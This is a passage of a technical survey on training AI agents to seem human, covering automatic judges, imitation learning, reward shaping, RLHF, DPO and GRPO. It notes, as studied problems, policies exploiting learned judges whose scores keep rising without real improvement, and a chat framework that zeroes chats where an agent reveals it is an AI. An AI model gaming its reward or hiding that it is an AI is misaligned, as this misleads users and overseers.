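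Classification using the 32-trait score identified the source of a conversation correctly 77.5% of the time, and the 16-trait version 77.1%. The human interrogators were right in 54.6% of the same games, but they had to choose between two live conversations, while the score was used to classify one transcript at a time. The interrogators also had no labelled examples, whereas the regression was trained on games with the same machines. GPT-5's 64.8% is the fairer comparison with the interrogators because it comes from the same task of choosing between two conversations.

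An automatic judge that identifies humans much more accurately than people do is useful for detecting machines, but its large lead is a warning sign if it is meant to measure perceived human-likeness. The interrogators correctly identified the human in 54.6% of games, so their choices differed from the true labels in the other 45.4%. Hasan and colleagues could have fitted the same sixteen weights to the interrogators' decisions, which came with the games. The resulting score would have been worse at finding humans but a more direct measure of who seemed human.

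Hasan and colleagues also tested the score on 146 medical conversations from another study, half with actors playing cancer patients and half with an AI patient. A randomly chosen human conversation outscored a randomly chosen AI one 91% of the time. The ordering held in the new setting, but the averages were −1.66 for the humans and −4.68 for the AI, so a cut-off at zero would have classified a typical human as a machine. The actors also wrote shorter turns than the AI, averaging 20 words against 25, which may explain part of the result because the score gives brevity a lot of weight.

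The gap between identification and perception is even clearer in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, collected 2,968 judgements from 397 people who listened to recorded dialogues. They then trained an audio model to predict human ratings on 18 dimensions, including rhythm, filler words and excessive agreement, and fitted a linear classifier to use those predictions to label speakers as human or machine. The classifier was correct 96% of the time, against 73% for the listeners. Some recordings contained only synthetic speech edited to sound like two people talking. Listeners took these for human in 36% of judgements, while the classifier did so for 7%.

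If developers used that judge's verdict as a reward, an agent would get little reward for speech that already convinced many listeners. The 18 intermediate predictions are closer to perception because they are based on people's ratings. Developers could keep the part that makes these predictions and fit the last step to listeners' verdicts.

### Training language models on the HAL score

To produce training examples, Hasan and colleagues wrote descriptions of 1,800 invented patients. For each patient, they generated seven complete conversations with a doctor, each written by a language model picked at random from a set of eight. GPT-5 then rated the patient's side of all 12,600 conversations on the sixteen traits.

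Seven conversations form 21 pairs. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least half a standard deviation, which left 7,175. The higher-scoring conversation in each pair became the preferred example and the other the rejected one. No real patient appears in these pairs. Average scores ranged from −5.38 for GPT-4.1 to −2.69 for Llama-3.1-405B, so the agent probably learned from many pairs to write more like one language model than another.

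The researchers used DPO to train seven language models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on the pairs. HAL scores rose for all seven, with no clear link between a model's size and its improvement. Since the researchers had used HAL scores to choose the training examples, the increase shows only that the training worked as intended.

The blind test with 69 people is better evidence. It produced 326 usable comparisons:

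| Model | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after HAL training | 227 | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before HAL training | 207 | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.3% |

HAL training may well have made the patients seem more human, but the eight-point gain doesn't firmly establish it. The win rates are not simple shares of comparisons won, because a "likely" answer gave the favoured model only three quarters of a win. Each rate also combines results against two opponents, one of them weak. The counts imply that the trained and untrained versions of Qwen were compared with each other 108 times. Hasan and colleagues don't report the result of those comparisons, but the overall ratings they calculated from the votes imply that the trained version would score about 55% against the untrained one. Chance could plausibly produce a lead of that size in 108 comparisons.

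### Learning from people's impressions

MotionCritic, the animation judge, learned from perception labels. For each pair of animations, its training reduces

L = −log σ(C(better) − C(worse))

where C is the network's score, "better" and "worse" record the annotator's choice, and σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, with a network supplying the scores. Every pair contains two machine-made animations, so MotionCritic practises the comparison that defeated the navigation classifiers, and it usually agreed with the annotators on new pairs.

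The two results do not isolate the effect of the labels, because MotionCritic had 46,740 training pairs and judged much shorter clips. But both animations in every pair would have had the same identity label, so a network trained on identity labels could not have learned from these pairs which animation was better.

Training a judge on human ratings does not guarantee that it will be accurate either. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* also tested MoBERT, an earlier judge trained on human ratings of 1,400 animations. It agreed with the annotators on 49% of pairs, no better than chance. MoBERT had far fewer training examples, and they came from a different study, so a developer cannot assume that a judge trained on human opinion will work on new material.

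### Language models that follow a checklist

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as the judge, without labelled data. Li and colleagues tested nine such models, all from 2025 or earlier, on their speech recordings. The models averaged 45% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several were strongly biased. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview classified most recordings as human, so it correctly identified 96% of the human dialogues but only 27% of those with a machine. *Echo-N1* (2025) also found that leading language models struggled to tell human sentences from machine-written ones, and trained its own judge.

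A checklist gives the language model narrower questions. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one throughout AnthroDial, a framework for training agents to chat like friends on a Chinese messaging service. Each agent gets a personality, a relationship, memories and a simulated clock. It decides what to write, how long to wait before sending it, and when to stay silent or end the chat.

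Evaluation begins with a validity check. A chat scores zero if the agent reveals that it is an AI, claims to be sitting beside its partner, says it has sent a photo in a text-only chat, or repeats an earlier message exactly. A large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, then checks the chat against yes-or-no items under ten headings. Five headings apply to each message: natural style, concision, personality, limits of knowledge, and rhythm. The other five apply to the whole chat: consistency with earlier facts, fit with the situation, emotional fit, initiative, and overall development.

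The score under each heading is the share of items passed. The judge takes a weighted average of these scores for each message and another for the whole chat. Each level contributes half of the final score out of 100. Song and colleagues also report strict acceptance, which requires every message to pass every item.

The two measures can differ sharply. Concision has four items and 9 of the 52 weight points for messages. If an agent over-explains in one of ten messages but passes everything else, that message scores 0.75 on concision, which lowers its weighted average to about 0.96. The chat still scores 99.8 but fails strict acceptance.

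AnthroDial first uses these judgements to select chats for the agent to imitate, which provided 16,436 examples of message decisions. It then uses them as the reward for reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several chats and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Finally, it uses them to grade the trained agent.

Seventy percent of the reward uses fixed weights for the ten headings, and the rest uses weights that change as the agent learns. For the changing part, the system keeps a running estimate, from 0 to 1, of the agent's ability under each heading and multiplies the heading's weight by 1.2 minus that estimate. An ability of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.7, while an ability of 0.95 gives 0.25, so weaker skills count for more. A second factor reduces a heading's weight when a chat's score is far from the agent's usual level. Song and colleagues borrowed this idea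 from the "zone of proximal development" in educational psychology, which refers to tasks just within a learner's reach.

Each model took part in 100 test chats, and these are the strict acceptance rates among valid chats:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning before each answer | 16% | 19% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without such reasoning | 0% | 13% | 18% |

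The best model without this training, Gemini-3.5-Flash, reached 32%. After training, the larger model passed every item on consistency with earlier facts in 95% of chats, up from 77%. Its pass rate for initiative fell from 98% to 88%.

These results show that the agents learned to satisfy the checklist as Qwen3.5-397B applies it. According to Song and colleagues, the practice chats used the benchmark's own pairings of personalities and situations, so the benchmark did not test the agents on new ones. The paper reports no comparison with human judges and cautions that the scores are not definitive evidence of human preference. The checklist also reflects its designers' ideas about good conversation. For example, one item is whether an agent offers comfort before solutions when the situation calls for it, but many real friends go straight to advice.

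### Checking a judge against people

To validate an automatic judge, developers need perception labels that they did not use to build it. The test should include pairs of the agent's own outputs from early and late in training, since the judge will have to rank those. If the judge agrees with people on about 80% of pairs, developers need roughly 250 pairs to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

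*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared language-model judges with human annotations on 50 samples. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a correlation with people of 0.34 on intention and 0.35 on style, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval around 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.56. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so the researchers used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, partly because its scores agreed with Claude's. But Claude's own agreement with people was weak, so Qwen's agreement with Claude is little evidence that Qwen agrees with people.

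The size of a judge's scores needs checking as well as their order, because many training algorithms reinforce a behaviour more strongly when its score is higher. MotionCritic picked the right animation in 85% of pairs, but its average loss was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a judge that was always 85% confident and right 85% of the time. Its score differences therefore reflect the strength of people's preferences less well than its accuracy suggests.

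The judge should also grade real human behaviour. *MirrorBench* (2026) tests language models that play the user in a chat with an assistant. It has its judge compare a human conversation with itself to estimate the highest score that real human behaviour can get. AnthroDial could use a similar control by grading real chats between friends. If many of these chats failed strict acceptance, a higher acceptance rate would not necessarily mean a more human-like agent.

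A judge can also be compared with how often people agree with one another. If two people choose the same behaviour only 70% of the time, a judge that matches one of them 68% of the time is doing nearly as well as another person would. A judge that identifies the true source much more often than people do is probably using signs they miss, and developers should identify those signs before using its score as a reward.

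Finally, researchers should not evaluate an agent with the same judge they used to train it. The MotionCritic researchers advise using their network for either training or evaluation, but not both. The training judge's scores can keep rising after people stop seeing improvement, so the final comparison needs new human judges.

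## Human demonstrations and hand-written rewards

Human judgements are expensive and automatic judges can be wrong. A developer could try to train an agent without either, by having it copy recordings of people or by writing rules that penalize behaviour that looks wrong. Both methods have produced agents that judges often mistake for people.

### Copying recorded behaviour

Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats copying as a prediction problem: given everything the person had observed so far, which action did the person take next? For B recordings, training reduces

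L = −(1/B) Σ ln π(a_t | o_≤t)

where the sum runs over every step of every recording, a_t is the person's action and o_≤t is everything observed up to that step. Language models begin in much the same way, by predicting the next word of human text.

The agent doesn't act during this training, so it never experiences the results of its own mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% chance of departing from human behaviour at each step of a 200-step task. If it recovered at once each time, it would spend an average of two steps off course. But a mistake can lead to a situation that no recording covers, where the agent hasn't learned what to do. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it spends an average of 114 steps off course. According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020), the total error from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

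Guo and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated hand by cloning 22 demonstrations of each of four tasks. The cloned policy succeeded in 40% of attempts to twirl a pen, but in no more than 2% of attempts at any other task, and in 11% of attempts overall. Judges still chose it over a real human recording in 24% of comparisons. RLPD succeeded in 68% of attempts overall, but judges chose it over the human recording no more often than they chose the cloned policy.

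More recordings help. The DeepMind team collected 610,608 episodes in which one person gave another an instruction in a virtual playroom, such as lifting an object, for a total of about two years of interaction. Even with this much data, the team also let its agents practise, using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a network called the discriminator learns to tell human recordings from the agent's attempts. The agent's reward at each step is

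r = −ln(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour came from a person. The reward is 0.11 when D is 0.1 and 2.30 when D is 0.9, so an agent that has gone off course gains by returning to situations in which people are usually found.

The discriminator is an automatic judge trained on identity labels, but it keeps learning as the agent changes, which makes it harder to exploit than a fixed classifier. If the agent matched people exactly, the best discriminator would always output 0.5. The discriminator can still learn the wrong distinction. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of one that memorises the exact colour of a few pixels in one human recording and ignores what the person was doing. To discourage this, the team randomly altered the images during training.

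### When human judgement becomes worth its cost

Another reason for the DeepMind team to collect demonstrations before training on human evaluations was that an untrained agent would rarely succeed. If it followed an instruction correctly once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator would have to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success. At 55 seconds each, the average length of the human episodes, that would take about 15 hours. The other 999 verdicts would all be failures, so they would not help training distinguish better actions from worse ones.

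A verdict of success or failure can't provide more information than its entropy, which is 1 bit when the two outcomes are equally likely but only about 0.011 bits when one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Nearly 90 verdicts on the untrained agent therefore provide at most as much information as one verdict on an agent that succeeds half the time. Comparisons can help because a judge may prefer one failed attempt to another, but the team still expected slow progress because early improvements are often too small to see.

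A formula for the gap between an expert and an agent explains why imitation is a good remedy:

V(expert) − V(agent) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q(s, a)

Here V is the average total reward, p(s) is how often the expert is in state s, and π* and π are the policies of the expert and the agent. Q(s, a) is the reward the agent would collect after taking action a in state s. The formula includes only states the expert visits. An untrained agent rarely reaches them, so people can't give it feedback on what it does there. If imitation brings π close to π*, the term in brackets and the gap both shrink. Human evaluation can then refine a policy that already behaves sensibly.

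This argument concerns agents that have to succeed at a task. When the goal is human-likeness, the starting policy can also come from training on a task reward. The navigation agents and the jumping humanoids learned without demonstrations, and judges still had plenty to compare. Judges need behaviour competent enough to differ visibly, and demonstrations are one way to produce it.

### Penalizing what looks wrong

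A developer who can name a fault can add a penalty for it, a technique called reward shaping. Ho and colleagues introduced a penalty for shaking and spinning. Guo and colleagues describe this penalty as effective but laborious to design by hand.

Besides the swinging camera and the collisions, Milani and colleagues noticed that the two earlier navigation agents sometimes moved too slowly. They kept the original reward and added three penalties:

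- a penalty for changing the camera angle by more than a set threshold in one step
- 0.05 for each collision with a wall
- 0.01 for each step in which the character covered less than 220 map units

Every step already carried a penalty of 0.01, so hitting a wall was now penalized as much as five extra steps, and a slow step twice as much as a normal one. The agent gained by walking around an obstacle if the detour took fewer than about five steps. Milani and colleagues also let it turn by six different angles on each side, from 18 to 90 degrees, where the earlier agents had three.

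The new agent and the earlier ones all reached the goal in about 60 steps, so differences in skill should not have influenced the judges. In the human-against-agent trial, 92 judges each compared six pairs of videos. The median judge picked the human in three of the six pairs, compared with five of six for each earlier agent. Milani and colleagues counted an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the median accuracy included 50%, and only the new agent passed.

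That is a strong result for three penalties and a few extra turning angles, although the study doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. All 92 judges saw the same six pairs, so the result depends on six recordings of the agent. The median of three out of six is also a coarse measure, because the average judge could still have done slightly better than chance.

A game can easily detect a collision, but other things are harder to measure. Milani and colleagues give the example of building a house in a video game in the same style as its neighbours. A person understands the instruction at once, but someone writing a reward for it would have to specify what counts as a house, which features make up the style and which nearby structures to compare.

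### Choosing from human movements

MAQ, short for Macro Action Quantization, combines demonstrations with a task reward. It does not penalize unnatural movements but removes most of them from the agent's options. At step t, the aim is to find the sequence of H actions

a_t, …, a_(t+H−1) = argmax E[ Σ γ^(i−t) R(s_i, a_i) ]

where the sum runs from i = t to t + H − 1, R is the task reward and γ makes later rewards count less. The agent may choose only from sequences that people produced.

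A recorded sequence rarely begins in exactly the agent's current state, and searching through all of them at every step would take too long. Guo and colleagues therefore compress the recordings into a small codebook. In their best agent, the process works as follows:

1. A window slides along each demonstration and cuts it into overlapping segments of nine actions.
2. An encoder network turns each segment m, together with the state in which it began, into a vector e.
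3. The program replaces e with e_k, the nearest of 16 vectors in the codebook.
4. A decoder network reconstructs the segment from e_k and the state.
5. Once these parts are ready, reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose among the 16 entries. The decoder turns each choice into nine actions, the hand performs them, and the policy chooses again.

Training the codebook reduces

L = ‖m − m̃‖² + ‖sg[e] − e_k‖² + 0.25 ‖e − sg[e_k]‖²

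where m̃ is the reconstructed segment, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The other two pull the codebook entry and the encoder's vector toward each other. Because the decoder also receives the state, the same entry can produce different movements in different situations.

Guo and colleagues kept three recordings of each task out of training and used two measures of how far each agent's behavior was from them. *Dynamic time warping* compares two sequences in order but allows either one to pause. The distance between 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2 is zero, because the second sequence only repeats its first value. *Wasserstein distance* ignores order and measures the least work needed to turn one set of states or actions into the other, as if each were a pile of earth to be reshaped. It could therefore fail to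 distinguish a hand that opens and then closes from one that closes and then opens, but dynamic time warping would distinguish them.

They converted each distance to a score:

score = 1 − (agent − human) / (random − human)

On the door task, the time-warping distance between state sequences was 193 for the held-back human recordings, 644 for random actions and 302 for MAQ+RLPD. MAQ+RLPD therefore scored 1 − 109/451 = 0.76. RLPD without MAQ nearly always opened the door, but its distance of 673 was farther from the human recordings than random actions were, so it scored −0.06. The human recordings used for training would score 0.80, so MAQ+RLPD was nearly as close to the held-back recordings as they were.

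Lengthening the codebook's segments from one action to nine raised MAQ+RLPD's success rate across the four tasks from 25% to 52%. The time-warping score for states also rose, from 0.46 to 0.56, but the Wasserstein score for actions stayed at 0.70. Single actions were enough to match how often people used each hand position, but the agent needed longer segments to put the positions in a useful order.

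In the blind ranking trial, MAQ made the largest difference to SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm that used no demonstrations, raising its win rate from 14% to 61%. The behavioural clone had a win rate of 43%. MAQ+RLPD had a win rate of 71%, close to the 74% for human recordings. But when judges had to pick out the human directly, they chose the recording over MAQ+RLPD 61% of the time, so the near tie may exaggerate how closely the agent resembled a person.

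An agent that copies human movement also copies its pace. People took an average of 451 steps to drive in the nail, but the simulator ended each attempt after 200. MAQ+RLPD succeeded in 56% of attempts and RLPD in 100%. With a limit of 450 steps, MAQ+RLPD reached 72%, but its distance from the recordings grew by 12% to 25%, depending on the measure. Judges preferred the slower MAQ+RLPD because it struck the nail several times, as they expected a person to do, while RLPD drove it in with one heavy blow.

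The method also depends on good demonstrations. When Guo and colleagues used only the quarter of the demonstrations with the lowest task rewards, success at opening the door fell from 93% to 3%. With a random quarter, it fell to 48%.

### Adding a second codebook

A single movement can include a broad reach, a fine adjustment and a grip, but MAQ represents each segment with one codebook entry. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiMAQ, which adds a codebook of smaller "subactions". For IQL and RLPD, HiMAQ matches the encoder's vector to one of 64 subactions, then matches that subaction to the nearest of 16 actions. The policy chooses a subaction, and the decoder receives the corresponding action.

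They tested HiMAQ on the same four tasks and recruited 22 judges:

| Agent | Similarity of state sequences | Task success | Chosen over a real human recording | Win rate in ranking trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAQ+IQL | 0.64 | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| HiMAQ+IQL | 0.67 | 68% | 38% | 51% |
| MAQ+SAC | 0.56 | 28% | 33% | 38% |
| HiMAQ+SAC | 0.63 | 32% | 34% | 52% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 0.56 | 52% | 37% | 48% |
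| HiMAQ+RLPD | 0.62 | 61% | 43% | 54% |

Human recordings had a win rate of 71% in the ranking trial. The agents' win rates cannot be compared with those in the first MAQ study because the opponents were different.

Every HiMAQ agent did better than its MAQ counterpart on all four measures, but some of the differences are small. If the judges' trials were evenly divided, each agent was compared with a human recording only about 53 times, so chance could easily explain the gap between 43% and 37%. The gaps of 14 and 15 points in the ranking trial are better evidence. Judges saw only clips from each agent's five best attempts out of 25. Most of the increase in IQL's success rate came from the hammer task, where it rose from 0% to 87%.

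The decoder still receives one of only 16 actions, so the extra codebook does not give the hand more movements to choose from. Luqman and colleagues also tried passing the subaction to the decoder, which lowered both similarity and success. When they kept HiMAQ's codebooks but had the RLPD policy choose directly among the 16 actions, success was 51%, about the same as MAQ's 52%. The improvement to 61% therefore seems to come mainly from having the policy choose among 64 entries, even though many of them lead to the same action. This is possibly because common human movements have more subactions, so the policy tries them more often while learning, but the experiments don't test this.

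### Motion priors for humanoid robots

A *motion prior* is a model of natural movement that guides a robot's training. An adversarial motion prior works much like GAIL: a discriminator learns alongside the policy and rewards movement that resembles human recordings. In *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this training is unstable and that a single style score doesn't show which joint needs correcting. They instead adapt human recordings to the robot's body and train a generator to predict the next natural pose from the current pose and the requested speed. The generator stays fixed while the robot learns. The robot earns rewards for matching the predicted joint angles and positions, and also for walking at the requested speed and staying stable.

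A robot can match human joint angles and still walk differently. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 adults with a Unitree G1 humanoid at 28 speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 metres per second. The manufacturer had trained the robot's controller with reinforcement learning and imitation. The robot's knee angle followed a similar pattern to a person's, but the knee used substantially more torque and power. At low speeds, the robot's ankle angle also lost much of the peak typical of human walking. The adults walked on a treadmill and the robot on the ground, which could account for some of the differences. Human judges watching a video might notice the ankle difference but could not see the knee's torque, so developers would have to measure and correct the torque separately.

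### What comparisons can add

Demonstrations cover only what people did while being recorded. All 25 hammer recordings end in success, so they probably contain little about what to do after dropping the hammer. Agents do get into such situations, and one judge complained that an agent "threw the hammer." A judge can compare two attempts to recover and choose the more natural one, even if no person has demonstrated either. Judges can also compare the movements of a robot whose body cannot reproduce a human movement exactly.

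Comparisons can also correct for faults in the recordings. People made the demonstrations by controlling the simulated hand remotely, which introduced some jerky movement. One judge in the study by Luqman and colleagues mistook a real recording for an agent because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice. On the pen task in the study by Guo and colleagues, only two judges ranked the human recording first, while six chose MAQ+IQL and five chose RLPD. A similarity measure rewards an agent for reproducing such faults, but a judge may mark it down for them. Training on the judge's choices would then make the agent seem more human but statistically less similar to the recordings.

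Comparisons can help set the size of each penalty in a hand-written reward. Milani and colleagues relied partly on expert opinion when they made the penalty for a collision equal to that for five steps. Judges could instead compare a character that brushes against a wall with one that takes a long detour, and a reward model could learn the trade-off from their choices. The model might also learn about faults nobody had thought to list. Milani and colleagues suggest collecting such preferences from players.

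The reward-shaping, MAQ and HiMAQ studies used human judges only after training. An agent trained with MAQ still chooses the movements in its codebook that earn the most task reward. A developer could add a reward for perceived human-likeness at this stage, when the agent already moves well enough for people's choices between its movements to be informative.

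## Training an agent on the preference signal

A training algorithm turns judges' choices into changes to the policy. The main options are reinforcement learning with a fitted reward model, DPO and GRPO. They differ in whether they need a separate reward model and whether the agent keeps producing new behaviour during training.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. It was unclear how anyone could write a reward function for that. They started from a randomly initialized policy and ran three processes at the same time:

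1. The policy acted in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the total reward predicted by a reward model.
2. The program picked pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chose the better clip, called the two equally good, or said they could not compare them.
3. The program refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

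The reward model predicts a reward for each step from what the agent observed and did. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the two clips' total rewards into P, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. Training reduces

L = −Σ [μ ln P + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over all comparisons, and μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ for a tie. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1, so P is 0.73. If the person chose the first clip, the loss is 0.31. If they chose the second, it is 1.31, and training raises the predicted rewards in the second clip and lowers them in the first.

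People sometimes click on the wrong clip, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. This keeps P between 5% and 95%, so no single answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss. Without that assumption, one wrong click on a pair whose totals differed by 10 would add 10. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their outputs, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

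Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, or under four seconds per comparison on average. This shows that the method can teach a behaviour nobody has written a formula for. But the researchers made the comparisons themselves and presented the result as a video, so it is little evidence of how untrained judges would rate the movement.

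Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On a task with a four-legged ant, human feedback worked better than feedback from a program that always selected the behaviour with the higher true reward, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour an upright ant.

People had to keep judging as the agent improved. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely. Training for human-likeness probably has the same problem. Comparisons between early walkers that keep falling over can teach a reward model that people stay upright, but they contain little information about which of two competent walks looks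 more natural.

### Later agents trained for success or a chosen behaviour

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how DeepMind used human feedback to further train agents in its virtual playroom that had already learned by behavioural cloning. People gave the cloned agents tasks, and raters later watched videos of some of these interactions and annotated them. The team fitted a reward model to the annotations and used it for reinforcement learning. In a live test, people gave the agents new tasks and judged whether the agents succeeded. The agents trained with reinforcement learning achieved 92% of human performance and succeeded more often than agents trained by imitation alone.

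*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar procedure for making a video game character consistently head for the left jump pad. Reward models trained on 100 to 500,000 comparisons were all good enough for this, although more comparisons generally helped. Because reinforcement learning took more than a day, the researchers first trained the agent to imitate the 20% of recorded trajectories that the reward model scored highest. This improved the results with every reward model.

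Neither project trained its agent to seem human. The DeepMind judgements were about success, and those in the game were about a behaviour the researchers had chosen. The figure of 100 comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how many a developer would need for human-likeness. It is easy to see whether a character reached the left jump pad, but a reward model for natural movement has to learn many subtle cues.

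### Why training stays near a starting policy

Christiano's robots began with random movements, so there was nothing worth preserving. A language model or a cloned game character already behaves sensibly, and developers usually penalize it for moving too far from that starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize

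E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, r is the reward and π_ref is the starting policy, also called the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

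The earlier example of two equally common replies, one scoring 1 and the other 0, shows the effect of β:

| Share of the favoured reply | Average reward | KL | Objective with β = 1 | Objective with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The best share is again 73% with β = 1, but it rises to 99.995% with β = 0.1, which leaves almost nothing for the other reply.

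Rafailov and colleagues name loss of variety as one of two dangers. The other is that the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. As the policy moves away from those responses, it receives high scores that no longer match what people would prefer.

Both dangers matter for human-likeness, because people's answers vary and judges rarely check for variety. From recordings or text, the starting policy may also have learned human habits that the judge doesn't look for. The penalty helps preserve these habits, but it also preserves unwanted ones. If the starting policy is an assistant that writes long, polite paragraphs, a large β makes that style harder to train away. Developers who want human-like replies can avoid this conflict by first training the model to imitate people and then using the result as the reference.

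Some developers leave the penalty out, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematics, where a rule-based program checks the answers. Such a check can stay reliable even if the solutions start to look unusual, but a learned judge of human-likeness may not.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It takes a prompt x, a preferred response y_w, a rejected response y_l and a frozen copy of the starting policy.

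The derivation begins with the best policy under the objective above:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to calculate. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. A policy therefore implies a reward for each response, namely β times the log of how much more likely the response has become since training began. Rafailov and colleagues put this reward into the loss used for reward models:

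L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ is again the logistic function. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference policy builds the KL constraint into the loss, so DPO needs no separate penalty.

Suppose a doctor asks a simulated patient how long their knee has hurt. The judge prefers "couple weeks i think" to "It has been hurting for approximately two weeks now." The model initially finds the formal answer far more likely, and some training changes the log-probabilities as follows:

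| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −20 | −12 |
| Log-probability after some training | −18 | −14 |
| Change | +2 | −2 |
| Implied reward with β = 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Before training, both implied rewards are zero, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. After training, they differ by 0.4, which gives the preferred answer a 60% chance of winning and reduces the loss to 0.51. The policy is still 55 times as likely to give the formal answer, down from about 3,000 times. A falling DPO loss shows that the policy has moved in the right direction from its starting point, but it may still usually produce the rejected kind of answer.

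With a larger β, the same change in the policy produces a larger difference in implied reward. With β = 0.5, the implied rewards would differ by 2 and the loss would be 0.13, after training had multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e^4, or about 55. With β = 0.1, training would have to multiply those odds by e^20, or about 485 million, to reach the same loss. A policy trained with a large β can therefore fit the comparisons while staying close to where it began.

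DPO makes larger updates the more wrong the implied rewards are, so a pair has little influence if they already strongly favour the preferred answer. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model in their tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

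The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected answer's fell by 6, the loss would again be 0.51. The lost probability would go to other answers, which no judge had compared. Developers should therefore read the trained model's output as well as track the loss.

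DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, ideally written by the starting model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the model to imitate the preferred responses. The pairs for HAL's DPO run came from eight language models, so they may differ from what HAL's starting model would write.

### Group relative policy optimization

GRPO generates new responses throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning as a less compute-intensive alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in a response. That network is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train, because the reward model usually scores only the finished response. GRPO replaces this network's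 estimate with the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

For each prompt, GRPO takes these steps:

1. The policy writes a group of G responses.
2. A reward model or an automatic judge gives each response i a reward r_i.
3. The algorithm converts each reward to an *advantage*, which shows how far it lies above or below the group's average:

   A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

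4. Every token in the response, meaning every word or piece of a word, receives that advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

To keep one update from changing the policy too much, GRPO maximizes the average over all tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response, and "clip" means that the algorithm treats any value outside the given range as the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards an increase to 12% but nothing beyond that. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 8% brings no further gain. The clipping limits each update, while the KL term limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point over the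 whole of training.

A response's advantage depends heavily on the other responses in its group. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers therefore often sample many more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt. If every response in a group gets the same reward, there is no basis for reinforcing one over another.

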